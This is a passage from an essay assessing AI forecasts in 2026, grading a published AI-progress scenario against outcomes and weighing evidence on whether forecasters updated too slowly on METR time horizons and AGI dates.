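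In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the pace at 58–66% by averaging over categories. The median of the individual predictions was 84%. They preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which they considered less important than what AI could do. In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to 70–90%, but they also dropped some predictions about 2025, so part of the increase may come from grading a different list.

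An average also hides large differences between measures. In the scenario, the largest AI company has revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's actual revenue at that time at about $65 billion. But the scenario also has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened, and the leading American companies were much closer together than in the scenario.

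In August, AI's speedup of software research was well behind most of the other measures, but in November, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. The two quantities are related but different, and both depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff and METR believe about work that outsiders can't see.

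The authors grade themselves, though they publish their individual predictions and admit clear misses. A more basic problem is that the scenario's most unusual claims are about 2027, and up to late 2026 it mostly continues trends that other people could also have extended. A pace of 75% is good evidence that the authors understood those trends, but little evidence that AI research will take off the way they describe.

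Nor does a pace below 100% mean that Kokotajlo and colleagues were too optimistic overall, since their medians were later than the scenario's dates.

### Whether forecasters updated too slowly

There is good evidence that many forecasters updated too slowly on mathematics and programming. The clearest case is the LEAP panel's forecast from April 2026, when the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That is 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend since 2019. But in August 2025, Greenblatt at Redwood Research had already calculated a doubling time of 135 days for that year. At that rate, the horizon would have reached about 5.6 hours by the end of 2026.

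METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed. The panel's longer-term answers were even more cautious. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings, so even with one doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. In November, METR measured a 50% horizon of about a working week. If the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter, as usual, it was already about 7 to 10 hours.

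It is much harder to show that forecasters updated too slowly about AGI. Most of the evidence people cite is the long run of revisions towards earlier dates. Suppose that Metaculus forecasters' probability of general AI by April 2030 rose from 10% when the question opened to 50% by February 2025. Forecasters who update correctly have at most a one-in-five chance of seeing such a rise, so these forecasters may well have started out too sure that AGI was far away. But an error in their first forecast wouldn't by itself show that they were too slow to correct it.

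If forecasters had been correcting their forecasts too slowly, the next revision should also have moved the median date for general AI earlier. Anyone who predicted this in February 2025 would have been wrong for the next eight months, as the median moved later, to 2033. By November 2026, it was back at April 2030.

Augenblick and Rabin's test compares how much a forecast moves with how much uncertainty the movement removes. If forecasters on Metaculus gave 35% in October 2025, their probability went from 50% to 35% and back. The movement is 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045, but the uncertainty ends where it began. Updating too slowly produces too little movement for the uncertainty removed, so this pattern looks more like overreaction to GPT-5 and then to the coding agents of 2026. A single question over 21 months can't prove overreaction either, since real news may have justified both changes.

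People also hear more about forecasters who change their minds, because someone whose date has not changed rarely has a reason to write a new post about it. After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Mowshowitz (2026) collected the reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. They included new forecasts from the AI Futures Project and Christiano, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also gave the sceptics a section.

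The LEAP panel avoids this problem by asking the same people again. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters predicted how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7 and the rise of humans is at level 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Only 15% of the group raised their forecast by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The question was about AI's influence rather than dates, but the results suggest that the typical expert's views changed much less than those of the people whose revisions get quoted.

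Forecasters also learn less about AGI from surprising test scores than they learn about the tests. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by late 2026. If they had known in advance how well AI would do at mathematics, many would probably have wrongly predicted larger economic effects.

By November 2026, some people thought forecasters were making the opposite mistake. Tadepalli (2026), who had at first largely confirmed METR's findings about Anthropic, argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people were updating too quickly. In his view, METR measured progress towards automating AI research, which most people who forecast late dates don't dispute. They doubt that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly lead to AI that outperforms experts at everything else, because that may require data that is slow to collect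 in some fields.

Tadepalli also thinks Anthropic's growing supply of compute for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration. If so, part of the acceleration would disappear when that supply grows more slowly. Neither argument depends much on whether forecasters were too slow before 2026.
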